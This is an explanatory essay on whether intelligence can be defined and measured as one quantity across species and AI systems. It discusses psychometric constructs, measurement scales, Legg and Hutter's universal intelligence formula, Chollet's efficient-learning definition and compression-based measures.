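# Can intelligence be defined and measured as a single quantity across species and artificial systems?

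## What it would mean for intelligence to be one quantity

Intelligence is a general name for abilities such as reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, mostly by combining results from a series of short tasks into one score, such as an intelligence quotient (IQ). Biologists study problem-solving in apes, crows and octopuses, and computer scientists score AI systems on large sets of tasks. People in all these fields, and in ordinary talk, rank intelligence, saying for example that a chimpanzee is smarter than a cow or that this year's chatbot is smarter than last year's. Such rankings seem to require one quantity that the chimpanzee, the cow and the chatbot all have in different amounts, as objects have different amounts of mass. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a quantity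 exists.

Intelligence also lacks an agreed definition. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) recounts that when two psychologists surveyed two dozen experts in 1986, they got two dozen definitions. The definitions overlap. A statement that 52 professors later signed mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, among other things. Gignac and Szodorai object that this is a list of examples, so a reader can't tell what else belongs on it.

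### "Smart" as a word without a stable meaning

Some writers argue that "smart" has no stable meaning, because what counts as smart depends on the task, the species and who is judging.

In *The Problem with "Animal Intelligence"*, the philosopher Justin E. H. Smith compares a macaque that uses a stick to get an apple with a blue whale that filters plankton and sings. The whale has no hands and little in the sea to make tools from, so its lack of tools is poor evidence about its mind. Smith likens choosing the smarter of the two to deciding whether a plumber or a ballerina should get an award. Researchers can test counting, block-stacking or self-recognition in a mirror, but he regards these as separate aptitudes with no general faculty behind them. He thinks "intelligence" is an honorific that people give to whatever reminds them of themselves.

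The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam (2024), in *What is intelligent life?*, describe how people judge the same animal clever in one situation and stupid in another. A California ground squirrel seems clever when it chews cast-off rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its body to hide its scent from the snake. It seems stupid when it freezes in front of a car, although freezing works well against its natural predators, which are sensitive to movement. The choice of test also brings in human standards. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* points out that researchers often compare animals with human infants or children and pick tasks that suit human strengths.

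Desmond and Haslam argue that observers see intelligence in creatures that surprise them. *Portia*, a jumping spider, can plan a winding route to its prey and follow it after losing sight of the target. The spiders had always done this, so only a change in observers' expectations made them seem more intelligent. Once observers have explained such behaviour as evolutionary programming, they tend to stop calling it intelligent. Something similar happens with machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, recall that chess was a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it, after which people reclassified it. A Scientific American article makes the same complaint in its title, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

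These are good observations about how people use a word, but they don't show whether there is anything to measure. Temperature is a quantity even though people's judgments of hot and cold also shift with the season and with whatever they touched last.

### Alexander's reply: a bundle of correlations

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, defends the word "intelligence" by comparing it with "strength". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would lift more free weights, beat her at boxing and wrestling, have a firmer grip, and so on. Each item can be divided further, for example into grip on a particular device on a particular day. People don't check every item, because the items are so closely correlated that they will probably all be true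 or all be false. The claim about Tyson is true and useful, and it doesn't assume a hidden essence of strength.

Tyson might beat the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger in a boxing match, while Schwarzenegger might lift more. Someone who insists that one of them must be *objectively* stronger has mistaken a shorthand for a real quantity. Alexander also says that people should drop the word "strength" if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither had anything to do with winning fights. The word's usefulness therefore depends on whether these abilities are correlated.

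Alexander treats intelligence the same way. Einstein is smarter than a toddler because he does better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and much else, but the question of whether he was smarter than Beethoven may have no answer. As evidence that these abilities go together, Alexander notes that scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, while grip strength in a person's two hands correlates at 0.76. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) But two sections of one school-type exam cover only a small part of intelligence, and grip in two hands covers only a small part of strength.

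Alexander then extends the principle to animals and machines, noting that humans beat chimpanzees, cows and fish on both halves of the SAT, and that the language model GPT-4 beats its predecessors on both. The animal comparison is weak. A cow scores zero on both sections because it cannot take the test, so its matching scores don't show how its abilities correlate.

A century earlier, the journalist Walter Lippmann had used much the same analogy against the intelligence testers. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagined a committee of sports experts told to devise tests, lasting an hour at most, that would measure every man's true athletic capacity for his whole career. The two arguments are compatible, because Alexander defends the use of a word, and people do talk sensibly about who is athletic, while Lippmann rejected the idea that an hour's testing could put a number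 on athletic capacity.

### Constructs, operational definitions and proxies

Psychologists call intelligence a *construct*, a trait that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from behaviour. Anxiety and self-esteem are also constructs, and Gignac and Szodorai include energy in physics. To measure a construct, researchers need an *operational definition*, which specifies the procedure for assigning it a value. The psychologist Edward Tolman defined hunger in his rats as the time since their last feeding. A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for the trait of interest. If a researcher uses "hunger" to mean the body's need for food, time since feeding is a proxy, because that need also depends on how much energy the rat has burned.

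The best-known operational definition of intelligence comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923): "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a narrow starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to widen it, though people often quote it as a joke or a confession. They could widen it by finding correlations, since a new measure that rises and falls with scores on the existing tests involves some of the same capacity. Boring applied this rule to animals too. He thought a maze or a puzzle-box measured some special ability, and he would not call it an intelligence test until someone had shown such a correlation.

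If the formula is taken as a complete definition, though, every new test defines a new trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that the physicist Percy Bridgman drew this consequence for physics in 1927. People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon with light signals. If the procedure *is* the concept, these are two concepts and strictly should have two names. By the same reasoning, two IQ tests with different questions define two intelligences, and a revised edition of either defines a third. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that this view makes every measuring method valid by definition, so nobody can ask whether a method is valid. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that it would multiply concepts endlessly, whereas scientists aim for a unified account.

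Bridgman allowed two procedures to share one name if they gave the same numbers wherever both applied. Rulers and light signals can be checked this way because both can measure middling distances. Tests used to compare species may lack this overlap. No crow can take a vocabulary test, for example, so we can't check whether it agrees with a puzzle-box in crows.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out how to establish *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the trait its users claim it measures. When no single procedure can settle this, researchers gather many kinds of evidence.

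In their made-up example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, so researchers look for results that the two interpretations predict differently. Suppose X also correlates at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with the students' career aims. Together, these results make the anxiety interpretation seem more likely than the ambition one, though none of them proves it alone.

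People can even come to trust a measure more than the standard that first justified it. They initially trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. Then they found that observers agreed better about the mercury than about how hot something felt, and that readings fell into regular patterns, such as steady melting points. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would have corrected a thermometer reading by touch. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar change with the early intelligence scale of the French psychologist Alfred Binet. Psychologists first valued it because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for another explanation for the teachers' view, such as poor study habits.

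This partly answers Smith, who argues that there can be no adequate test of intelligence without a coherent account of it. People began measuring temperature before they had such an account of heat. But the parallel is incomplete, because thermometers eventually had the support of a physical theory as well as agreement among measurements. Agreement with teachers is a much weaker basis for trusting an intelligence test.

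Consistency alone is not enough either. Boring noted that people who repeat a test cannot change their scores much, which makes the test reliable, but a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. A test that is valid for one kind of test-taker also may not be valid for another. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence operationally as the most a person can do on a *novel* standardised task with objectively right answers, and they give machines a matching definition. By this definition, a machine that has practised on the questions shows achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, even if its answers match those of a person seeing the questions for the first time.

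### What the numbers permit

Even a valid test may produce numbers that support fewer conclusions than they seem to. Lippmann (1922) warned in *The Mystery of the "A" Men* that intelligence scores are easy to mistake for readings from a foot rule or a pair of scales. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later classified measurement scales by what their numbers mean, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces his examples.

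An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. On the hardness scale for minerals, for example, a higher number means a harder mineral, but the difference between two numbers doesn't show how much harder. Stevens classed raw test scores as ordinal. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts. A *ratio* scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number but not the temperature, which rises from about 283 to 293 kelvins, or under four percent.

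Suppose three animals solve 4, 9 and 16 puzzles, and a researcher wants to read the counts as amounts of intelligence. The gaps between the counts are 5 and 7. If the counts show only how the animals rank in intelligence, their square roots (2, 3 and 4) would serve just as well, and the gaps between those are equal. So the claim that one animal is as far above a second as the second is above a third requires an interval scale, and the claim that one is twice as intelligent as another requires a ratio scale. IQ is a standard score, which places a person relative to the average of a reference group. Stevens listed standard scores under interval scales with a question mark. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's categories to guide the design of statistical software. One can accept that objection and still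 require a ratio scale for the claim that one animal is twice as intelligent as another.

### Two tasks and the choice of weights

Forming a single number is difficult even with only two tasks. Here are invented scores for three test-takers, with two ways of averaging them.

| Test-taker | Word puzzles | Mazes | Average, equal weights | Average, mazes weighted three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
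| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 35 | 37.5 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

A beats B on both tasks, so A comes out ahead under any positive weights. This comparison requires only an ordinal scale for each task. A and C each win one task, so their ranking depends on the weights. If word puzzles have weight *w* and mazes have weight 1 − *w*, A's lead over C is 40*w* − 20(1 − *w*), or 60*w* − 20, which is positive only if *w* is above one third. The scores don't determine what *w* should be. Stretching the maze scale can also change the ranking. If C's 80 becomes 130, the order on mazes is unchanged, but C's equal-weight average rises to 85 and passes A's.

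Einstein ranks above the toddler however the abilities are weighted, but whether Tyson ranks above Schwarzenegger depends on the weights. The more closely a set of abilities correlates, the fewer pairs there will be whose ranking depends on the weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that comparisons between humans, animals and AI systems are mostly of the second kind. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to sort and weigh them. One model might assign a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about equally plausible, that gave a very different result. They argue that "human-level" intelligence is no better as a standard, because it favours what humans happen to be good at, such as spelling, which apes do badly, over abilities humans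 lack, such as detecting electric fields in water.

This is a strong argument against a precise score for everything, but a weaker one against rough rankings, because many plausible weightings may rank a particular pair the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this when they say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. How often the weightings disagree is an empirical question.

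### Covariation, a common scale and a common cause

Arguments about "one intelligence" often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether abilities vary together within a single population, so that people or mice that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In people they do, and psychologists summarise what the scores share as *g*, the general factor.

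One scale can cover several populations only if a given score reflects the same amount of the trait in each, a condition called *measurement invariance*. Correlations within one group don't guarantee this. Desmond and Haslam illustrate the problem with tool use. In humans, skilled tool use goes with counting, planning and understanding other minds, because children develop these abilities together. Sea otters also use tools, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that they can probably count. Alexander's SAT correlation comes from people who sit exams, so by itself it is evidence only about them.

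A total score on intelligence tests could measure a common cause of the individual scores, or it could be an index that only summarises them. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) draw this distinction in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. The Dow Jones average, for example, is an index that summarises share prices but does not cause economic growth. If test scores have a common cause, any suitable set of tests will measure it, and swapping some tests for others changes only the precision. If the total is an index, different tests make a different composite, and the choice between composites is practical, such as which best predicts success at school or work. In that case, they say, Boring was right that intelligence is what the tests measure. Positive correlations between scores don't establish a common cause, because abilities that help one another develop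 would also produce them. A word can also be useful without a single cause behind it, as "strength" is, even though Alexander explains the correlations between measures of strength by health, age, hormones and training.

Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2003 that a trait may cause *differences between* people's scores while playing no causal role within any one person. On this view, even a real common cause of differences in IQ would not have to be a mechanism operating within any individual. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied that a trait which causes anything must do so within individuals, and *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) discusses that dispute.

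### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that researchers often hold without stating them. *Realists* think that intelligence is a single computational process in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. *Pluralists* think that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in its own ecological and evolutionary setting, and that ranking across systems is therefore impossible or meaningless.

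Realists and pluralists both use desert ants as a test case. An ant keeps track of the distances and directions it has walked and uses them to compute the way home. This works very well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists infer that no single method is best. Realists answer that ants and humans are both approximating a solution to one abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that this problem exists only in the analyst's description and that the ant is not solving it. The octopus, which does much of its neural processing in its arms, leads to a similar dispute. Realists say that the computation matters regardless of where it happens, while pluralists consider the body part of the intelligence. It is hard to see what observation would settle either dispute, since each side rejects the other's description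 of the facts.

Oldenburg and colleagues object to pluralism because if every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then practically every surviving species is intelligent and the word can't be used to distinguish between them. They suggest that pluralists would do better to compare other properties, such as how efficient an agent is in its setting or how dangerous it is to other agents.

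Many researchers hold views between these two. A researcher can believe in a universal process and still test each ability separately, because no universal test is feasible yet. AI benchmarks that report a score for each domain and then an overall ranking combine the two views. Alexander fits neither view neatly, since he ranks frogs, cows, chimpanzees and humans but denies that the ranking requires an essence.

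A realist who wants a complete ranking, including pairs like A and C, still has to say how much each environment counts. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 with a formula that gives every environment a weight in advance.

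## Formal definitions that produce a single number

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this phrase mathematically, producing a formula intended to apply to people, animals and programs without favouring any species or culture.

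### Universal intelligence, term by term

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An *environment* is whatever returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so an agent does well by always guessing one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can find a better guess. The agent also learns its goal from the rewards, as a dog that can't follow an explanation learns from treats what its trainer wants.

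The *expected reward* is the total that an agent collects in an environment, averaged over chance. This total depends on when the counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 per round and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by including only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1 over all time, so how much early success counts depends on the environment.

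There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen *reference machine* (roughly, a programming language). For example, a short program can print a trillion zeros with a loop, but almost certainly no short program can print the results of a trillion coin flips. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K).

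They favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An IQ test may ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Test-setters mark 58 wrong only because they consider it more intelligent to choose the simpler rule.

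The universal intelligence of an agent π is then the weighted sum of its expected rewards V over all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter estimated how some agents would score. An agent that acts at random would score low. So would Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess, which is a single environment that takes a fairly long program to describe. A simple learner that records which actions led to reward would score higher than Deep Blue. Remembering its last two actions would raise its score, and also planning a step ahead would raise it further. The highest score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected future reward. Legg and Hutter didn't know where to place humans, but thought they might not score very high because much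 of the brain is specialised for handling signals from human sense organs.

### What happens when the reference machine changes

In an invented example, two agents, R and S, face only two environments, a coin game and a maze. On one reference machine, the coin game has a program of 2 bits and the maze has a program of 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

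| Agent | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Score, coin game 2 bits and maze 5 | Score, coin game 5 bits and maze 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.234 |

On the original machine, R scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.231, which is more than twice S's score. On the other machine, R scores 0.9/32 + 0.2/4, or about 0.078, which is exactly a third of S's score, although neither agent's behavior has changed. R and S each win one environment, just as test-takers A and C each won one task, so their ranking depends on the weights, which the formula takes from the reference machine.

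The choice of universal machine can greatly change the weights in the formula, because program length is an exponent. Any universal machine can simulate any other, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program, namely the length of the translator. A three-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of eight, and a translator of 100 bits could change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Computer scientists often treat the choice of machine as harmless because the added length is bounded, and three bits hardly matter for a string whose shortest program takes a million bits.

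Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They suggest using only simple reference machines, and they expect the choice among these to make little difference for highly capable agents. They report that natural choices of machine did not much affect the order of their simple agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one.

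*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. It takes AIXI built for one reference machine and defines an environment in which AIXI's first move brings zero reward forever, while any other first move brings full reward forever. Another reference machine can give this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight, so that AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent with a different first move scores at least 0.999. A related construction can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

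A badly chosen machine can also make AIXI perform badly, because AIXI uses the same weights as its starting beliefs. Suppose it begins almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward for ever. As long as the routine yields some reward, AIXI never departs from it, so it never discovers its mistake. If the task is to predict binary digits and the routine gets one in three right, this AIXI does worse than random guessing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that adding exploration to the agent can ease this problem. Exploration improves the agent's behaviour but doesn't determine which weights to use for the score.

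Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has turned "natural" into a rule that excludes them. Requiring that a new machine and some ordinary machine each be able to simulate the other with a short translator might not exclude the machine that traps AIXI in its routine, since it may need only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine. Someone would also still have to choose the ordinary machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by working out which ones the others can simulate most easily, but the average he was looking for does not exist.

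The score always depends partly on the choice of reference machine, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. Ordinary reference machines might still rank most pairs that people care about, such as a person and a chess computer, in the same order, but nobody has shown this.

Test-taker A beat B on both tasks and so ranked higher under any positive weights. Leike and Hutter also show that no agent has this advantage over another across all computable environments, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does at a certain point and punishes everything else. Einstein does worse than a toddler in an environment that rewards only behaving like the toddler. Calling Einstein more intelligent requires giving such environments little weight, which is reasonable but is a decision about which environments matter.

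*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting the environments. Occam's razor is useful for choosing between hypotheses, but it's less clear why skill at a simple game should count eight times as much as skill at a game whose program is three bits longer.

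### From the formula to a test

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for something requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those keep running without producing anything, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it.

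Legg and Hutter reply that a good definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. Researchers could still estimate universal intelligence by generating many random programs, using them as environments and weighting the results. They could make complexity computable by counting a program's running time as well as its length.

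José Hernández-Orallo had already used this idea in his C-Test, which consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, each with a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12, and the next letter is g, because the sequence alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. Every question has one explanation much simpler than any alternative, which makes the choice of reference machine less important. According to Legg and Hutter, people's results on the C-Test were intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that test-takers only watch and predict, whereas in the real world they must also act.

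Hernández-Orallo and others later pursued what they call universal psychometrics, the attempt to measure people, animals and machines on one scale. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave an interactive test of this kind to people and to Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The people and the program earned similar scores.

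The test probably missed most of what separates people from Q-learning, because its small artificial worlds gave people little use for their knowledge of objects, language and other people. Taken at face value, the result would mean that a program that can't hold a conversation or find its way across a room is about as intelligent as a person. Legg and Hutter had allowed for surprises of this sort, but the universal test, unlike Binet's scale by 1955, had no long record of agreeing with other evidence. Its conflict with everything else known about people and Q-learning was therefore a reason to doubt the test.

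### No free lunch, and whether humans are general

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general intelligence. They show that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and must guess a third. Of the eight possible three-digit strings, the rule "repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the rule "give the opposite of the last digit" is right for the other four. If all eight strings are equally likely, no rule can be right more than half the time.

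The usual reply is that some possible problems are more common than others in the real world. If 000 and 111 come up more often than the other strings, repeating the last digit is the better rule. Legg and Hutter answer the objection this way by favouring environments with short programs in their formula. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a similar point about physics in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he describes our universe as a specialised environment because of its particular laws.

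This reply works against the theorem, but it makes the ranking depend on which problems come up. A desert ant and a blue whale face different problems, so someone averaging over real problems must still choose whose problems to count.

Chollet thinks human intelligence is broad but specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a flat map. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than one of the simplest algorithms, which always goes to the farthest remaining point. People also do well at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three, and can't really do it in four. Chollet, like Alexander, compares intelligence to physical ability. Human bodies can do many things they didn't evolve to do, such as skydiving, but even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus.

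In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of being general is an illusion. His example was chess, which he says humans play terribly because they lack the memory to search through many possible moves. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, disagreed in a post on X. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. LeCun had made the same case in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

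Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone play it as well as Magnus Carlsen does.

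LeCun and three colleagues then developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They want to replace AGI with a different goal, an AI that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps in human skill. Their answer to Hassabis, quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, is that a brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems even under ideal conditions.

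A rough count makes this plausible. Sixty on/off signals can form 2⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁸, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ rules for answering yes or no to each pattern. If a complete description of a brain took 10¹⁵ bits, there could be at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ brains, far too few to have one for each rule. Hassabis could accept this count because he allows the system extra memory, and because most of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn.

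LeCun and Hassabis can both be right, because LeCun is talking about what people do well with the brains they have, and Hassabis about what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory. But the kind of generality Hassabis describes can't serve as a measure of intelligence, because every universal computer has it. Even a home computer from the 1980s could compute anything computable if it had unlimited memory and time. LeCun's argument doesn't rule out a measure, since people may be specialised and still differ in how well they do across the tasks that matter to them. The definition from Goldfeder and colleagues depends on someone deciding what counts as "important".

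### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet concludes that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a program can excel at a task if its makers gave it the answers or if it practised millions of times. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from practice to the final test. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at an unfamiliar game, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent by this definition.

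In Chollet's formal definition, the intelligent system produces a "skill program" during a training phase, and the skill program is then tested on new situations without the system's help. When a neural network learns a video game, for example, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. Many programs that people call smart are therefore, in Chollet's terms, products of intelligence.

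Chollet measures the difficulty of generalising using program length, as Legg and Hutter do. He takes the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice and asks how many bits of instructions are needed to turn it into one that does well enough on the test. He then divides that number by the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the instructions take 400 bits, the difficulty is 0.4. If the practice program already passes the test, the difficulty is 0, and passing is no evidence of an ability to adapt.

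Chollet treats simplicity differently from Legg and Hutter. The simplest program that fits past situations leaves out whatever those situations didn't require, some of which might be useful later. Chollet argues that the program best prepared for an uncertain future may therefore be longer than the simplest one.

This definition also gives some reason to stop calling behaviour intelligent after learning that evolution built it in. If the jumping spider *Portia* is born with most of what it needs to plan a route to its prey, then by Chollet's definition its success comes mainly from prior knowledge and is little evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula counts the success in full, since only the rewards matter. The two definitions can also rank an adult and a five-year-old differently, because the adult can do far more but the child may be turning experience into new skills faster.

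To calculate Chollet's quantity, researchers would need several things that they don't have:

- They can't calculate the lengths of the shortest programs, for the same reason that they can't calculate universal intelligence.
- They don't know exactly what people are born knowing. Chollet relies on a theory called Core Knowledge, which lists basic assumptions about objects, about agents with goals, about small numbers and about space. He calls it a credible foundation but accepts that psychologists haven't established the full list.
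- They have no common unit for experience. It's not obvious how to compare five years of a child's life with the text that a language model trains on.
- They must decide how much each task is worth and how well a system has to do to count as having solved it. Chollet says openly that these choices are subjective.

His own benchmark of visual puzzles, ARC, applies the idea without calculating the formula, by using puzzles that should require only core knowledge.

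Chollet thinks that a measure of intelligence must refer to a particular range of tasks, so he rejects a single absolute scale. He also thinks that human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess for now. Legg and Hutter introduced their formula partly to remove this focus on humans, but Chollet does not see it as a bias to remove. A test built on his view would measure how efficiently a chimpanzee or a crow learns the sorts of things that people learn.

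*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion comes down to it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) separates intelligence from efficient learning. It defines intelligence as the ability to take some examples of a concept and produce new ones that a chosen set of judges can't tell from the originals. A language model with fixed parameters learns nothing new, but it still counts as intelligent by this definition if its answers are good.

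Ng accepts that this makes intelligence specific to each concept. After 15 to 30 days of training, pigeons sorted images of breast tissue into cancerous and healthy with up to 95 percent accuracy, so a pigeon can be highly intelligent at this task and hopeless at most others, such as writing code. Ng suggests that more general intelligence would cover more concepts, but counting concepts requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. The definition is also so broad that it applies even to a species that produces new generations, so, like pluralism, it distinguishes poorly between surviving species.

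### Prediction and compression

Another group of definitions, including a measure David Gamez proposed in 2021, is based on prediction. Prediction is closely related to file compression, because a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits by giving shorter codes to the letters it rates as more probable. An ideal code uses 1 bit for a letter given a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a letter given a probability of 1/8. OpenAI's 2026 proposal to use perplexity as a measure of intelligence relies on the same relation between probability and code length.

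The computer scientist Matt Mahoney suggested text compression as a test for AI in 1999. Legg and Hutter report that the best programs of their day needed about 1.5 bits per letter of English, while people, who can draw on grammar, logic and knowledge of the world, needed about 1 bit. The test is easy to run and gives an exact number. But Legg and Hutter point out that a young child knows a great deal about getting around in the world, almost none of which would help compress an encyclopedia. The test would be even less useful for measuring intelligence in other animals, such as crows.

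In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) uses compression differently, to measure how much a system can do for its size. Choi defines "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of its full description in bits. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂(100)/700, or about 0.01. A single logic gate has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so its density is 1/4, about 25 times that of the table.

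Few people would call a logic gate more intelligent than a multiplication table, or find the comparison useful. Choi puts less weight on a system's density than on how it changes as problems get larger. A table has to grow with every new problem it covers, so its density falls towards zero. A fixed multiplication program can handle longer and longer numbers without growing, so its density rises without limit, and Choi then says that the system "knows" multiplication. This usefully separates general methods from memorised answers. But it sorts systems into kinds, separately for each subject, such as arithmetic or chess, so it wouldn't show whether a crow or a chess program is more intelligent overall.

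Choi's definition and Legg and Hutter's can rate the same system at opposite extremes. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Choi calculates that a table for 100-word conversations would need about 10⁴⁰³ bits and have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter say it doesn't matter whether an agent uses a clever method or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's early moves in a table. A large enough table could therefore score nearly perfectly on Legg and Hutter's formula and near zero on Choi's, so the two don't measure the same quantity.

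Formal definitions disagree so much that readers need a way to choose between them. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a scientific definition of an everyday word is more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. In his view, it should be exact, simple, reasonably close to ordinary use, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to general laws. The zoological concept of a fish departs from older usage by excluding whales, but it proved more useful to science. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but unrelated to what people mean by the word.

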